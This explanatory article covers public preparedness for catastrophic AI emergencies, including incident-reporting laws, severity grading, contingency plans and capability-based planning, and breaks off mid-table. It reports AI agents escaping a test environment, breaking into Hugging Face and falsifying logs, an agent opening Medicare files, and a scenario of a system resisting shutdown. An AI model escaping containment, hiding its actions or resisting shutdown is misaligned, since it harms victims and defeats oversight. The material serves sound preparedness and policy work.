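# Public Preparedness for Catastrophic AI Risks: Warnings, Drills, Supplies and Contingency Plans

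## Which AI emergencies the public could prepare for

Public preparedness for catastrophic AI risks means what governments, companies and households do in advance to reduce the harm from disasters that artificial intelligence causes or worsens. It includes plans, warnings, drills, and stores of food and medicine, and nearly all of its methods come from older work on storms, epidemics, power cuts and nuclear attack. It does not include making AI systems safe, which is a much larger field and would leave little to prepare for if it succeeded completely.

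Public discussion of AI emergencies spread beyond specialists in autumn 2026. Over the summer OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents (programs that act on computers without step-by-step instructions) had escaped a test environment and broken into another firm, Hugging Face. Small Wars Journal (2026) listed further reports of possible rogue behaviour from Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, then warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One security executive called this "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* reports that in October industry insiders told reporters they expected a major incident within six to twelve months, but the insiders were anonymous and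 their opinion should be given limited weight. Meanwhile Britain asked households to store water and three days of food. PJ Media's *33 Countries Are Telling Their Citizens to Stockpile Supplies As Threats Multiply* (2026) relayed a press count of governments giving household advice, but most of that advice concerned storms, war and cyberattacks in general.

### Preparedness, prevention and the emergency cycle

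Prevention makes a disaster less likely, while preparedness reduces the harm when one happens. The glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) distinguishes the two. Its entry *Prevention* gives dams, bans on settlement in high-risk zones, and immunisation as examples. *Preparedness* (2017) covers the knowledge and capacities that let governments, organisations, communities and individuals anticipate, respond to and recover from a disaster. Its examples include stockpiles, arrangements for evacuation and public information, training, and contingency plans. A contingency plan sets out in writing who does what, with which powers and resources, if a given event happens.

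For AI, prevention includes testing a model before release and guarding it against theft. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week and a household that stores water are examples of preparedness.

Emergency managers usually arrange their work as a cycle. According to TechTarget, the US National Governors Association named four phases in 1979: mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery. Mitigation means lasting changes that lower the risk or the damage, such as sturdier buildings, and some versions of the cycle replace it with "prevention". Response is the short period when saving lives comes first, and recovery is the long return to normal. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) draws preparedness, response and recovery as a circle with mitigation at the centre, because communities can mitigate at any point, including while they rebuild, according to its *Mitigation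 and the Emergency Management Cycle*. China's emergency law also has four phases, but it combines prevention and preparedness in the first and makes monitoring and early warning a separate phase. A Chinese standards committee has since adopted that scheme for AI emergencies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

People who write about AI often use "preparedness" for what an emergency manager would call prevention. The paper on China, for example, uses "emergency preparedness" to mean measures that make catastrophe less likely. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for efforts to "predict, detect, or prevent" urgent AI threats, though it also recommends response plans and drills. "Resilience" can also include prevention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives four examples of resilience measures: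 screening orders for synthetic DNA, response protocols for cyberattacks, media literacy programmes, and keeping a human in the loop of automated decisions. The first and last are mostly preventive. Citizens therefore can't tell from the name of a government's AI preparedness programme whether any of it would help them during an emergency.

Prevention is much better than preparation, but Brian Jackson, a researcher at the American institute RAND, argues that societies need both because some AI accidents will happen anyway. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that small failures in a complex system combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, with little slack in time or capacity, operators cannot work out what is going wrong before it spreads. Perrow concluded that some accidents in such systems are inevitable, however good the safety devices.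 In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) adds that companies are now putting fast and unpredictable agents into these systems, so societies should expect "normal AI accidents".

His observed cases are small incidents in which agents wiped a company's code, leaked information or disrupted a commercial platform. He estimates the costs of larger accidents by analogy with cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters, and they range from millions of dollars to billions. Even the worst of these accidents would fall well short of a national catastrophe. His argument is a good case for preparing for many middling disasters, but it offers much less evidence on the separate question of whether anyone can prepare for extreme ones.

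An AI emergency is a fast-moving event that an AI system causes or makes much worse, and that threatens many lives or essential services. A wiped codebase is too small to qualify. *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“*, from the Czech public broadcaster's ČT24, includes mass unemployment among the feared effects of AI. That is serious enough to qualify but too slow, and sirens and stored water would not help with it.

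### All-hazards planning

Wasil and colleagues noticed that AI-related risk was absent from the National Preparedness Report, the US government's review of how ready the country is. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), the standard American manual for local planners, provides for annexes on cyber incidents, pandemics, power outages, volcanic ash and much else, but not on AI.

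This is less alarming than it sounds because the manual is based on all-hazards planning, which means preparing for the effects that many emergencies share, whatever the cause. Floods, wildfires and chemical spills arrive at different speeds and cover different areas, but any of them may force a town to order an evacuation and open shelters, and running a shelter involves the same work each time. Planners therefore describe the common tasks once, in a base plan, and use annexes for whatever is specific to one hazard. They don't have to plan for everything, though the name leads some people to think so. Government Technology's *All-Hazards Doesn't Mean Plan for Everything* explains that planners use risk analysis to choose which dangers deserve attention, then build functions, such as warning and sheltering, that are useful in most of them.

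Planners can prepare for the effects of an emergency without knowing its cause. A town without running water needs water whether a storm, a saboteur or software stopped the pumps. This is an advantage for AI, because nobody can describe the first large AI emergency in advance, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that it is difficult to prepare for unknown future incidents.

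All-hazards planning makes two assumptions that might not hold in an AI emergency. FEMA assumes that most incidents start locally and that outside help then arrives as the affected area needs it. If an attack struck many regions at once, each would have fewer neighbours able to send help. All-hazards planning also assumes that officials can tell people what to do and that people will believe them.

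### Four kinds of AI emergency

Published lists of AI dangers overlap heavily. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists more autonomous cyber weapons, wider access to the know-how for biological weapons, and malfunctions that cause massive damage. Wasil and colleagues also built scenarios around cyber threats, biological weapons and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists AI-generated content as a danger. For the public, the effects of these four kinds of emergency matter more than their causes.

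Most people would experience an AI-aided cyberattack on infrastructure as a loss of power, water, card payments or phone service. For *The Big One* (2026), Axios consulted seven former officials and security experts and described attacks that could shut hospitals and black out cities. In its account, AI makes attacks faster and larger, turning intrusions that defenders could have managed into a crisis. A partial precedent, involving neither an attacker nor AI, occurred in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Nobody outside the company had any warning. The United Nations glossary, *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*, lists critical infrastructure failures among sudden-onset disasters.

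The same glossary lists epidemics as slow-onset, and an AI-aided outbreak would probably look to the public like any other, with reports of an unusual illness, then official notices, then full hospitals. The worry is that AI could help someone make or release a pathogen when they could not have done it alone. AI's role would matter a great deal to investigators but would change little about a family's protective actions (the things people can do to reduce harm to themselves or others). These would still be keeping away from other people, wearing masks, taking a vaccine or medicine if one exists, and having enough supplies at home to stay in. The main difference may be timing, because a deliberate release could begin in several cities at once, leaving many people with much less warning than they get when a disease starts far away.

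Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it, is harder to picture. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees. The mildest, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are not severe or lasting. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* considers more serious failures that could widely disrupt essential services. The most severe incidents are those from which no recovery is possible. ČT24 reported a warning from Anthropic, published on 12 October 2026, that AI systems able to copy themselves unstoppably across the internet might be only months away.

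The public might not see an AI emergency coming. In the scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote, the danger grows out of public view inside one company, where a system speeds up AI research, becomes able to resist being shut down and wins the staff's trust. A few worried employees do not know whom in government to call.

Household supplies could still matter in a loss of control, because a government might have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain a runaway system, leaving people without power or communications. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the harm from such measures as a problem in its own right. If people could get through a week of these outages, their government could consider a shutdown that it otherwise could not. The same paper notes that the public cannot tell how well existing plans would survive a nationwide loss of infrastructure.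 It also expresses hope that resilience could keep some incidents from becoming unrecoverable, but institutions would have to provide that resilience. Household supplies would not help stop a system that had already defeated every attempt to contain it.

A collapse of trusted information would happen during another crisis, such as an attack or a flood. People would encounter forged statements, fake footage and chatbots giving confident wrong answers about events still under way, and could no longer tell which instructions were genuine. British researchers proposed in early 2026 that AI companies show prominent warnings when users ask chatbots about unfolding events, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026). Even if the direct damage were small, the indirect damage could be large, because sheltering, evacuating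 and boiling water all depend on people hearing the instructions and believing them.

Nobody has yet lived through a catastrophic AI emergency, so the entries below are inferences from blackouts, epidemics and written scenarios.

| Kind of emergency | Likely warning time | Area affected | How the public would notice | What an ordinary person could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided cyberattack on power, water, payments or communications | None, or a few hours | One city to several countries | Services stop | A good deal: use stored water, food, light and cash, listen to a battery radio, check on neighbours |
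| AI-aided disease outbreak | Days to weeks after the first known cases; less if it starts in many places | Local at first, possibly worldwide | Reports of illness, official notices, full hospitals | A good deal: stay in, wear a mask, accept vaccines or medicine, live off supplies |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Unknown; developers may have some, the public perhaps none | Any place that depends on networks; the whole world in an extreme case | As unexplained outages, or not at all | In a limited case, the same as in a cyberattack; in an extreme case, almost nothing |
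| Collapse of trusted information during another crisis | None beyond that of the other crisis | Wherever the other crisis is, and often further | Contradictory alerts, forged officials, wrong answers from chatbots | Something: choose official sources beforehand, check a message before acting on it or passing it on |

Most of what an ordinary person can do falls in the first two rows, and nearly all of it is advice that emergency managers already give for storms and influenza. That overlap is a good reason to take the advice. But a home emergency kit is useful for less extreme emergencies than those in the direst warnings about AI, and claims that it addresses those warnings deserve suspicion. Official preparation is also patchy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges resilience efforts against AI "uneven and largely untested", and places response protocols for cyberattacks among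 the more mature.

A real event might also move from one row to another. RAND ran a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions in an invented emergency, that began with a cyberattack the US government was struggling to attribute. About a week later, in game time, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. A household in that scenario would have experienced the week as an ordinary cyberattack, and its stored water would have been just as useful. The president's advisers were in a harder position because they had to recommend a response before they knew the cause.

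## How an AI emergency would be noticed, reported and graded

An official can warn the public only after someone has noticed a problem and reported it. This is easy with a hurricane, because satellites track the storm for days and a weather service issues forecasts, but AI emergencies have no equivalent system. The first signs would appear inside a company, on a victim's computers or in the network traffic that a security agency monitors, and the people who saw them might have no reason to call an emergency manager.

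### Where the signal can be lost

The developer is usually best placed to notice an AI emergency, since it holds the records of what its systems did. Its staff may still overlook an incident or mistake it for a bug. Once they recognise it, they have reasons to keep quiet, including fear of lawsuits or embarrassment and the hope of fixing the problem first. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, worried employees did not know whom in government to call. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has since partly addressed this by protecting employees who take evidence of a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team with the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

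Victims often notice the damage first without knowing its cause. A hospital that finds its records locked will call its IT contractor and the police, who will probably treat the case as an ordinary crime. SB 53 lets any member of the public report an AI incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so it could lawfully leave an accurate report from a hospital unread. New York has adopted the same rule.

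A security agency can compare attacks on many victims and may spot a pattern that no single victim could see. But working out who or what is responsible takes time. In RAND's exercise, the players needed about a week of game time to learn that AI agents were behind the attack. An agency may also withhold what it knows to protect its sources or keep watching an intruder.

A report can reach the right office promptly and still go no further. California's emergency office and attorney general may forward reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 does not require them to. Before forwarding anything, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the company's cybersecurity and national security. Neither California nor New York requires its office to staff the reporting line at night. Neither state requires the officials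 who receive a report to decide whether the public needs a warning. This last gap is the most serious, because the public might not be warned even if everyone earlier in the chain did their job.

### Two delays in 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents give some idea of how long these steps take. Neither was an AI emergency, because neither threatened many lives or essential services.

AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where programmers share AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July 2026. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days after it began. OpenAI concluded four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably done it, according to the technical report it published in August. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they tried to conceal their activity by falsifying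 logs.

An alert to every phone on 11 July would have achieved nothing, because no service that households depend on had failed and people had no action to take. A narrower warning could have helped Hugging Face's users and the operators of similar sites. Users could have changed their passwords and access keys and checked recent downloads for tampering, and operators could have searched their own logs. The disclosure on 16 July still left time for some of this. But the most valuable message would have been a private one to OpenAI, which was in the best position to stop the agents. Such a message only works if the sender can tell whose agents they are and the company has a security contact who answers.

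The other delay was much longer, at 84 days by the reported dates. An OpenAI agent opened files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

The obvious people to warn in this case were those whose files the agent opened. They could have watched for false claims in their names and for callers who knew a suspicious amount about their health. That would have helped only if someone misused the files, and the agent may have opened them without passing them on. Early notice would have helped the government more than the patients, because it could have secured the system and looked for other intrusions while the evidence was fresh. Letters would have been enough to warn the patients. But if an agent had altered prescriptions, doctors would have needed to know within hours, and a delay of 84 days could have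 led to deaths.

Those 84 days could reflect slow detection, slow disclosure or both. A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay in disclosure. The American deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly could take months to discover one and still report it on time.

### What the reporting laws require

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws cover "frontier" models, meaning those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

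The European Union's AI Act imposes its own duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains. The European deadlines in the table come from that paper's summary of the code.

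The strictest of the four schemes is only a proposal. Ortega modelled it on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research (*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, 2025).

| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, any appropriate authority | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which involve actual harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
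| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in imminent danger, any appropriate authority | The same four | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has grounds to believe, that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents, including disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five for serious cybersecurity breaches; other limits for other harms | Reports go to regulators |
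| Ortega's proposal | Providers of publicly deployed frontier systems | A government agency | Any event that weakens the provider's written safety argument | Immediately, and within 24 hours of discovery at the latest | Not among the proposed steps |

The gap between 15 days and 72 hours has attracted attention, but the triggers matter more. Under SB 53 a critical safety incident can be any of the following:

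- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or takes them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

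"Catastrophic" here means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. The deception clause does not apply to a test designed to elicit deception.

Under this wording, the Medicare incident would probably not have been reportable, because opening files injures nobody. The Hugging Face attack might have qualified under the deception clause, because the agents falsified logs. But the clause requires deception aimed at the developer, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were hiding from their victim. They could also point out that the attack took place during a safety exercise, although a hacking exercise is not necessarily designed to elicit deception. New York uses the same definitions, so its shorter deadline would not have settled whether the incidents had to be reported.

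The 24-hour rule has a related weakness because it covers an imminent risk of death or serious injury only if the event already meets one of the four definitions of a "critical safety incident". If a developer learned that a runaway system was about to cut a city's power but had not yet hurt anyone, neither state's law would clearly require a call to the authorities unless the system had also deceived the developer. Most developers would surely call anyway. When the rule does apply, the developer chooses which authority to inform. Telling a police department with jurisdiction could be enough, so the state's AI office might not hear until much later.

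Europe's reporting trigger is closer to what the public would experience, because a serious disruption of infrastructure counts even if nobody is hurt. Two days is still a long time to wait for a report during a blackout. The provider must also know that its model was involved, which may take longer to establish.

Ortega's scheme is meant to identify dangers before they cause harm. Each provider would write a "national security case", a structured argument that its system poses no unacceptable danger. It might claim, for example, that the system cannot help a technically skilled person without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit weaknesses in real software. If evidence emerged that such a person had used the system to do this, the provider would have to report it, even if no attack had followed. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause and require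 changes from every relevant provider. Of the four schemes, this one links reports most directly to an emergency response.

One problem with the proposal is that providers would write the claims, and a vague claim is hard to weaken. Another is that a very careful provider might overwhelm the agency with minor reports. The scheme also covers only systems that the public can already use, so it could miss an accident during testing. Ortega accepts that providers could in principle write such cases for internal use too, and that customers may need their own way to report. SB 53 already covers internal use and requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from such use, every three months by default.

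Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. They have respectable reasons, since a detailed report could help an imitator or hamper the response, and companies may be franker in private. The European code encourages frankness by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. An anonymised annual summary is useless as a warning, but the exemptions don't forbid officials to issue one based on a confidential report. Officials would have to decide to do so without any procedure to guide them, while also protecting the company's secrets.

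The penalties are light. California can fine a large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up to $1 million for failing to report. New York can fine such a developer up to $3 million for repeat violations. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report, but these fines do not apply to them. California's emergency office may let developers report under an equivalent federal rule instead, even if that rule does not require them to send the state anything. New York has the same option but requires copies, which seems wiser because a state office may have to act on the reports.

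### Grading an incident before anyone knows the cause

Once a report arrives, officials have to judge how serious it is. With a severity scale, different agencies can describe this in the same terms and tie each level to an action, such as waking a minister. The US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema, published in 2016, runs from 0 to 5. Level 0 is for unsubstantiated or inconsequential events. A level 1 incident is unlikely to affect public health, safety, the economy, national security or public confidence. A level 2 incident may affect them, a level 3 incident will probably have a demonstrable effect, and a level 4 incident will probably have a significant one. Level 5 is for imminent threats to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives. Incidents at level 3 or above count as "significant" and call for a coordinated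 federal response.

The schema grades events by their likely consequences, which is the right starting point for AI emergencies because officials can assign a grade without knowing who or what is responsible. If half a country loses power, that is a level 5 event whether a foreign army or a faulty program caused it.

China has a scale specifically for AI. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Four levels are also standard in Chinese emergency management, where warnings run from blue through yellow and orange to red. But Chinese AI rules mainly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophe, according to the same paper, so a high grade might mean that a chatbot had spread forbidden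 content rather than that lives were in danger. Under the guidelines, companies are also expected to identify and handle emergencies in their own services, and a company that grades its own incident has a reason to choose a low level.

The top level of an AI severity scale would be the easiest to agree on. The paper on China defines an AI catastrophe as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, a threshold it describes as consistent with both SB 53 and the top tier of China's disaster relief plan. The middle levels are harder to define because harm alone is a poor guide to severity there. The Medicare incident would probably rate 1 or 2 on the American schema, the same as a clerk snooping through the same files. Unlike the clerk, though, an AI model may have thousands of copies running at once, and if one does something its developer did not intend, others may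 do it too.

An AI scale therefore needs a separate rating for control as well as one for harm. The control rating could be crude, with four levels: the system has stopped; it is running but its operator can stop it; nobody can find it or stop it; or nobody knows which of these is true. An official grading the Hugging Face attack on 12 July would have rated harm as low and control as unknown, and control would have stayed unknown until OpenAI's finding on 20 July. Eight days at that rating would be a good reason to call the large developers and ask them to check their systems, but not to frighten the public, and the threshold for a public warning should be decided separately.

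Officials would also need to grade early and correct themselves openly. Japan's nuclear regulator first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4 on the seven-level international scale, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident began. By then people had long since evacuated, so the rating was little use as a guide to action. An AI grade should include the time officials set it, their confidence about the cause, and a fixed hour for the next review. A suspected cause should never delay or lower the grade. In RAND's exercise, a team that held the incident at a moderate level because it looked like familiar hacking would have been wrong for a week.

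### Notice across borders

An AI incident can start in one country and cause harm in another, as the Medicare case showed. The bodies to which California may forward a report under SB 53 do not include foreign governments. New York lets its office decide whether to forward reports. Under these laws, Australia would have to depend on the US federal government or the company to learn of such an incident.

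Nuclear accidents once had the same problem. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days after the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, and other countries learned of it after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Within months, governments had adopted a convention requiring states to promptly notify others of any accident whose radiation could reach them. Sweden could measure the radiation and trace it by the wind, but a government that finds an unknown AI agent in its computers has less evidence of where it came from.

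The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents after their summit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that neither government had yet said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

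Experts who spoke to VOA gave different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the victim of the Hugging Face attack had been Chinese, the attack would have met Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

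The channel would be most useful when an accident looks like an attack. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, an early call from Washington could stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an act of war. But a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so the caller would need to offer evidence, which might reveal how its models work or where its defences are weak. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

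He also pointed out that before the United States or China can warn the other about a serious incident, its government needs to hear about it from its own companies. Chinese regulations already require incident reports. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the US government might learn of an incident only if the company reported it voluntarily or a state office chose to forward a confidential report.

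The US and China made little progress in November, and by late in the month the public evidence showed only an agreement to build an incident channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments had agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later there was still no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the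 next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That measure is preventive and would not help anyone send a warning.

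## Contingency plans and emergency powers

Early warning of an AI emergency helps only if the officials who receive it know what to do next. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) points out that the new reporting laws assume a government can work out what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage. The laws don't specify how it would do this, so a contingency plan should. Governments have such plans for floods and epidemics, but mostly just proposals for AI emergencies.

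### What a plan has to settle

Suppose card payments and mobile phones fail across a region on a Friday evening, and investigators suspect a swarm of AI agents. A usable plan would already name a trigger, the event that puts the plan into operation. "A million people unable to pay by card for six hours" is a good trigger because officials can check it quickly. If the trigger were "a serious AI incident", they would argue about whether AI was responsible. The plan would also name a lead body, since the cyber agency, the central bank, the telecoms regulator and the police could each reasonably claim to be in charge. It would list that body's powers, such as ordering a company to suspend a service, and the laws that grant them. It would also list resources, including staff on call, generators, banknotes, and radios that work without the mobile network.

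The plan should specify who will speak to the public, through which channels and with what prepared wording. Finally, it needs a condition for standing down and a person who decides when that condition is met. This end point is unusually hard to write for AI. A flood is over when the water goes down, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that a contained hostile AI system may have left dormant copies on other machines. If officials stood down too early, those copies could restart the emergency.

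### Four proposals

Most published proposals concentrate on what should trigger an emergency response, who should lead it and what powers they should have. Wasil and colleagues asked what the US government could detect, and how it could respond, in each of three scenarios. In the cyber scenario, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and in the biological one, users get round a public model's safeguards. They recommend a new AI emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's national security advisers. They also recommend stationing auditors inside AI companies, as the nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants, so that the government relies less on what companies choose to report.

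RAND's 2025 report on AI loss of control found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found that developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating a risk, and that governments and developers did not share a definition of the term.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, proposes the most far-reaching emergency powers. He sets aside cases in which people could never regain control, since no response plan would help, and divides the rest into accidents and adversarial systems. In an accident, AI systems might compete for electricity or money faster than their supervisors could follow. Breaking the links between the systems would end the trouble, so he proposes circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, as when a stock exchange halts trading. An adversarial system would adapt to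 its opponents' actions, so he proposes increasingly severe measures that leaders authorise one step at a time. These include containment, which means cutting a system off from the computers, networks or power it needs. At the most extreme step, he would accept catastrophic damage to society to prevent an existential disaster.

This scheme requires leaders to know which kind of incident they face, which the players in RAND's exercise did not know for a week. Circuit breakers are better suited to this uncertainty because they react to a measurable fault, whatever its cause. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce them now with fairly little political difficulty. A government with no plan should probably start with circuit breakers, but some will trip by mistake, so it would also need to prepare for the resulting outages.

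China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" beside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In Chinese landslide policy, a similar phrase means enlisting residents to watch for cracks in a slope, but it is unclear what residents would watch for in the case of AI.

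The paper proposes that Chinese regulators require developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures, which would apply once tests show that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. This fits the first two phases of China's emergency system, prevention and early warning. James Zhang and his co-authors acknowledge the paper's limits, comparing their subject to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

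| Proposal | Trigger | Who acts | What it offers the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | "Red lines" set in advance for each scenario | A new federal unit, with clearer duties for existing agencies | Nothing directly; none of the ten recommendations concerns warnings or supplies |
| RAND, 2025 | None agreed; developers should write escalation protocols | Developers, governments and AI safety institutes | Nothing directly in its summary of recommendations |
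| *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026 | Automatic for accidents; authorised step by step for adversaries | Operators of circuit breakers; national-security authorities | Sturdier supplies of food, medicine and power, to limit the harm from containment |
| *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026 | A model crosses a capability threshold in tests | Developers, under a regulator's mandate | Protection through prevention; little for people already in an emergency |

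The thin last column is less of a problem than it seems, because emergency managers already know how to run shelters and distribute water. An AI plan can leave that work to them, but it has to specify when the AI specialists call them, what the specialists may tell them about a secret investigation, and who decides if the two groups disagree. For example, security officials might want to cut a region's phone network to contain an incident while the ambulance service is relying on it. If the plan covered only the AI system, officials would have to resolve that conflict during the emergency.

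### Preparing without a forecast

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list from 2008 to 2020, yet Mengesha and colleagues note that planners failed to anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. Forecasts about AI are even less reliable, since experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude. In capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security, planners avoid relying on a forecast by imagining many different emergencies and asking what a government would need to be able to do in each.

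The method begins with a library of scenarios in four classes: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control, and the use of AI to concentrate power. Planners divide each class using three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight combinations. For cyberattacks, they ask whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the capability, and whether the AI system takes the decisive action without a person's approval. The questions for loss of control are different and include whether AI systems have been improving themselves. The planners look for a scenario to fit each combination, preferring the more severe if several fit. Four full classes would contain 32 scenarios, but the paper's stated matrix size is 28, and one of its charts shows 29.

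Planners who use the axes have to consider cases they might otherwise ignore. In an earlier American exercise of this kind, 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also weighted toward terrorism.

Next come the capabilities. Each pairs an action with its object, such as "contain" with "deployment", and the full list has 65. Raters then judge every capability against every scenario. They use three gates, scored 0 or 1, and two scales, scored from 1 to 3:

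- Applicable (A): the scenario creates a need for the capability. If it doesn't, the raters leave the other scores blank.
- Deployable (D): a competent government could improvise the capability in time, without specific preparation.
- Necessary (N): nothing else could realistically take its place, so the response fails without it.
- Effectiveness (E): from 1, no different from doing nothing, to 3, which changes the course of the crisis.
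- Externalities (X): from 1, where the action costs only money and effort, to 3, where it does harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were barely at risk.

The scenario's severity score (S) is 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

In one invented cell of the matrix, copies of a popular shopping agent running on millions of people's phones start exploiting a flaw in the payment system. Nobody intends harm, many people have the capability, and no person approves the attacks. Card payments fail after six hours and the mobile network after twelve. The severity is 1. The response capability is "inform the public", which here means telling people what has failed and where they can get food and medicine without a card.

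The raters first choose when to judge it. They pick the earliest point in the timeline when a need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. At hour six people cannot pay, ministers can see this, and phones still work, so A = 1. A good message would help people find food and medicine but would not restore payments, so E = 2. Banks and broadcasters could pass on much the same information, so N = 0. The message costs little, so X = 1.

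For D, the raters look at the last moment before delay would make the action less effective or more harmful. Here, that is just before the phones fail at hour twelve. If no office had wording prepared or the authority to send it, six hours might be too short. The raters would then set D = 0, meaning the government has to prepare this capability beforehand.

The last step is a decision rule, which expresses what the government cares about. The paper offers five:

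| Rule | A capability counts if | Result for the invented cell |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret: it helps and rarely backfires | A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Passes |
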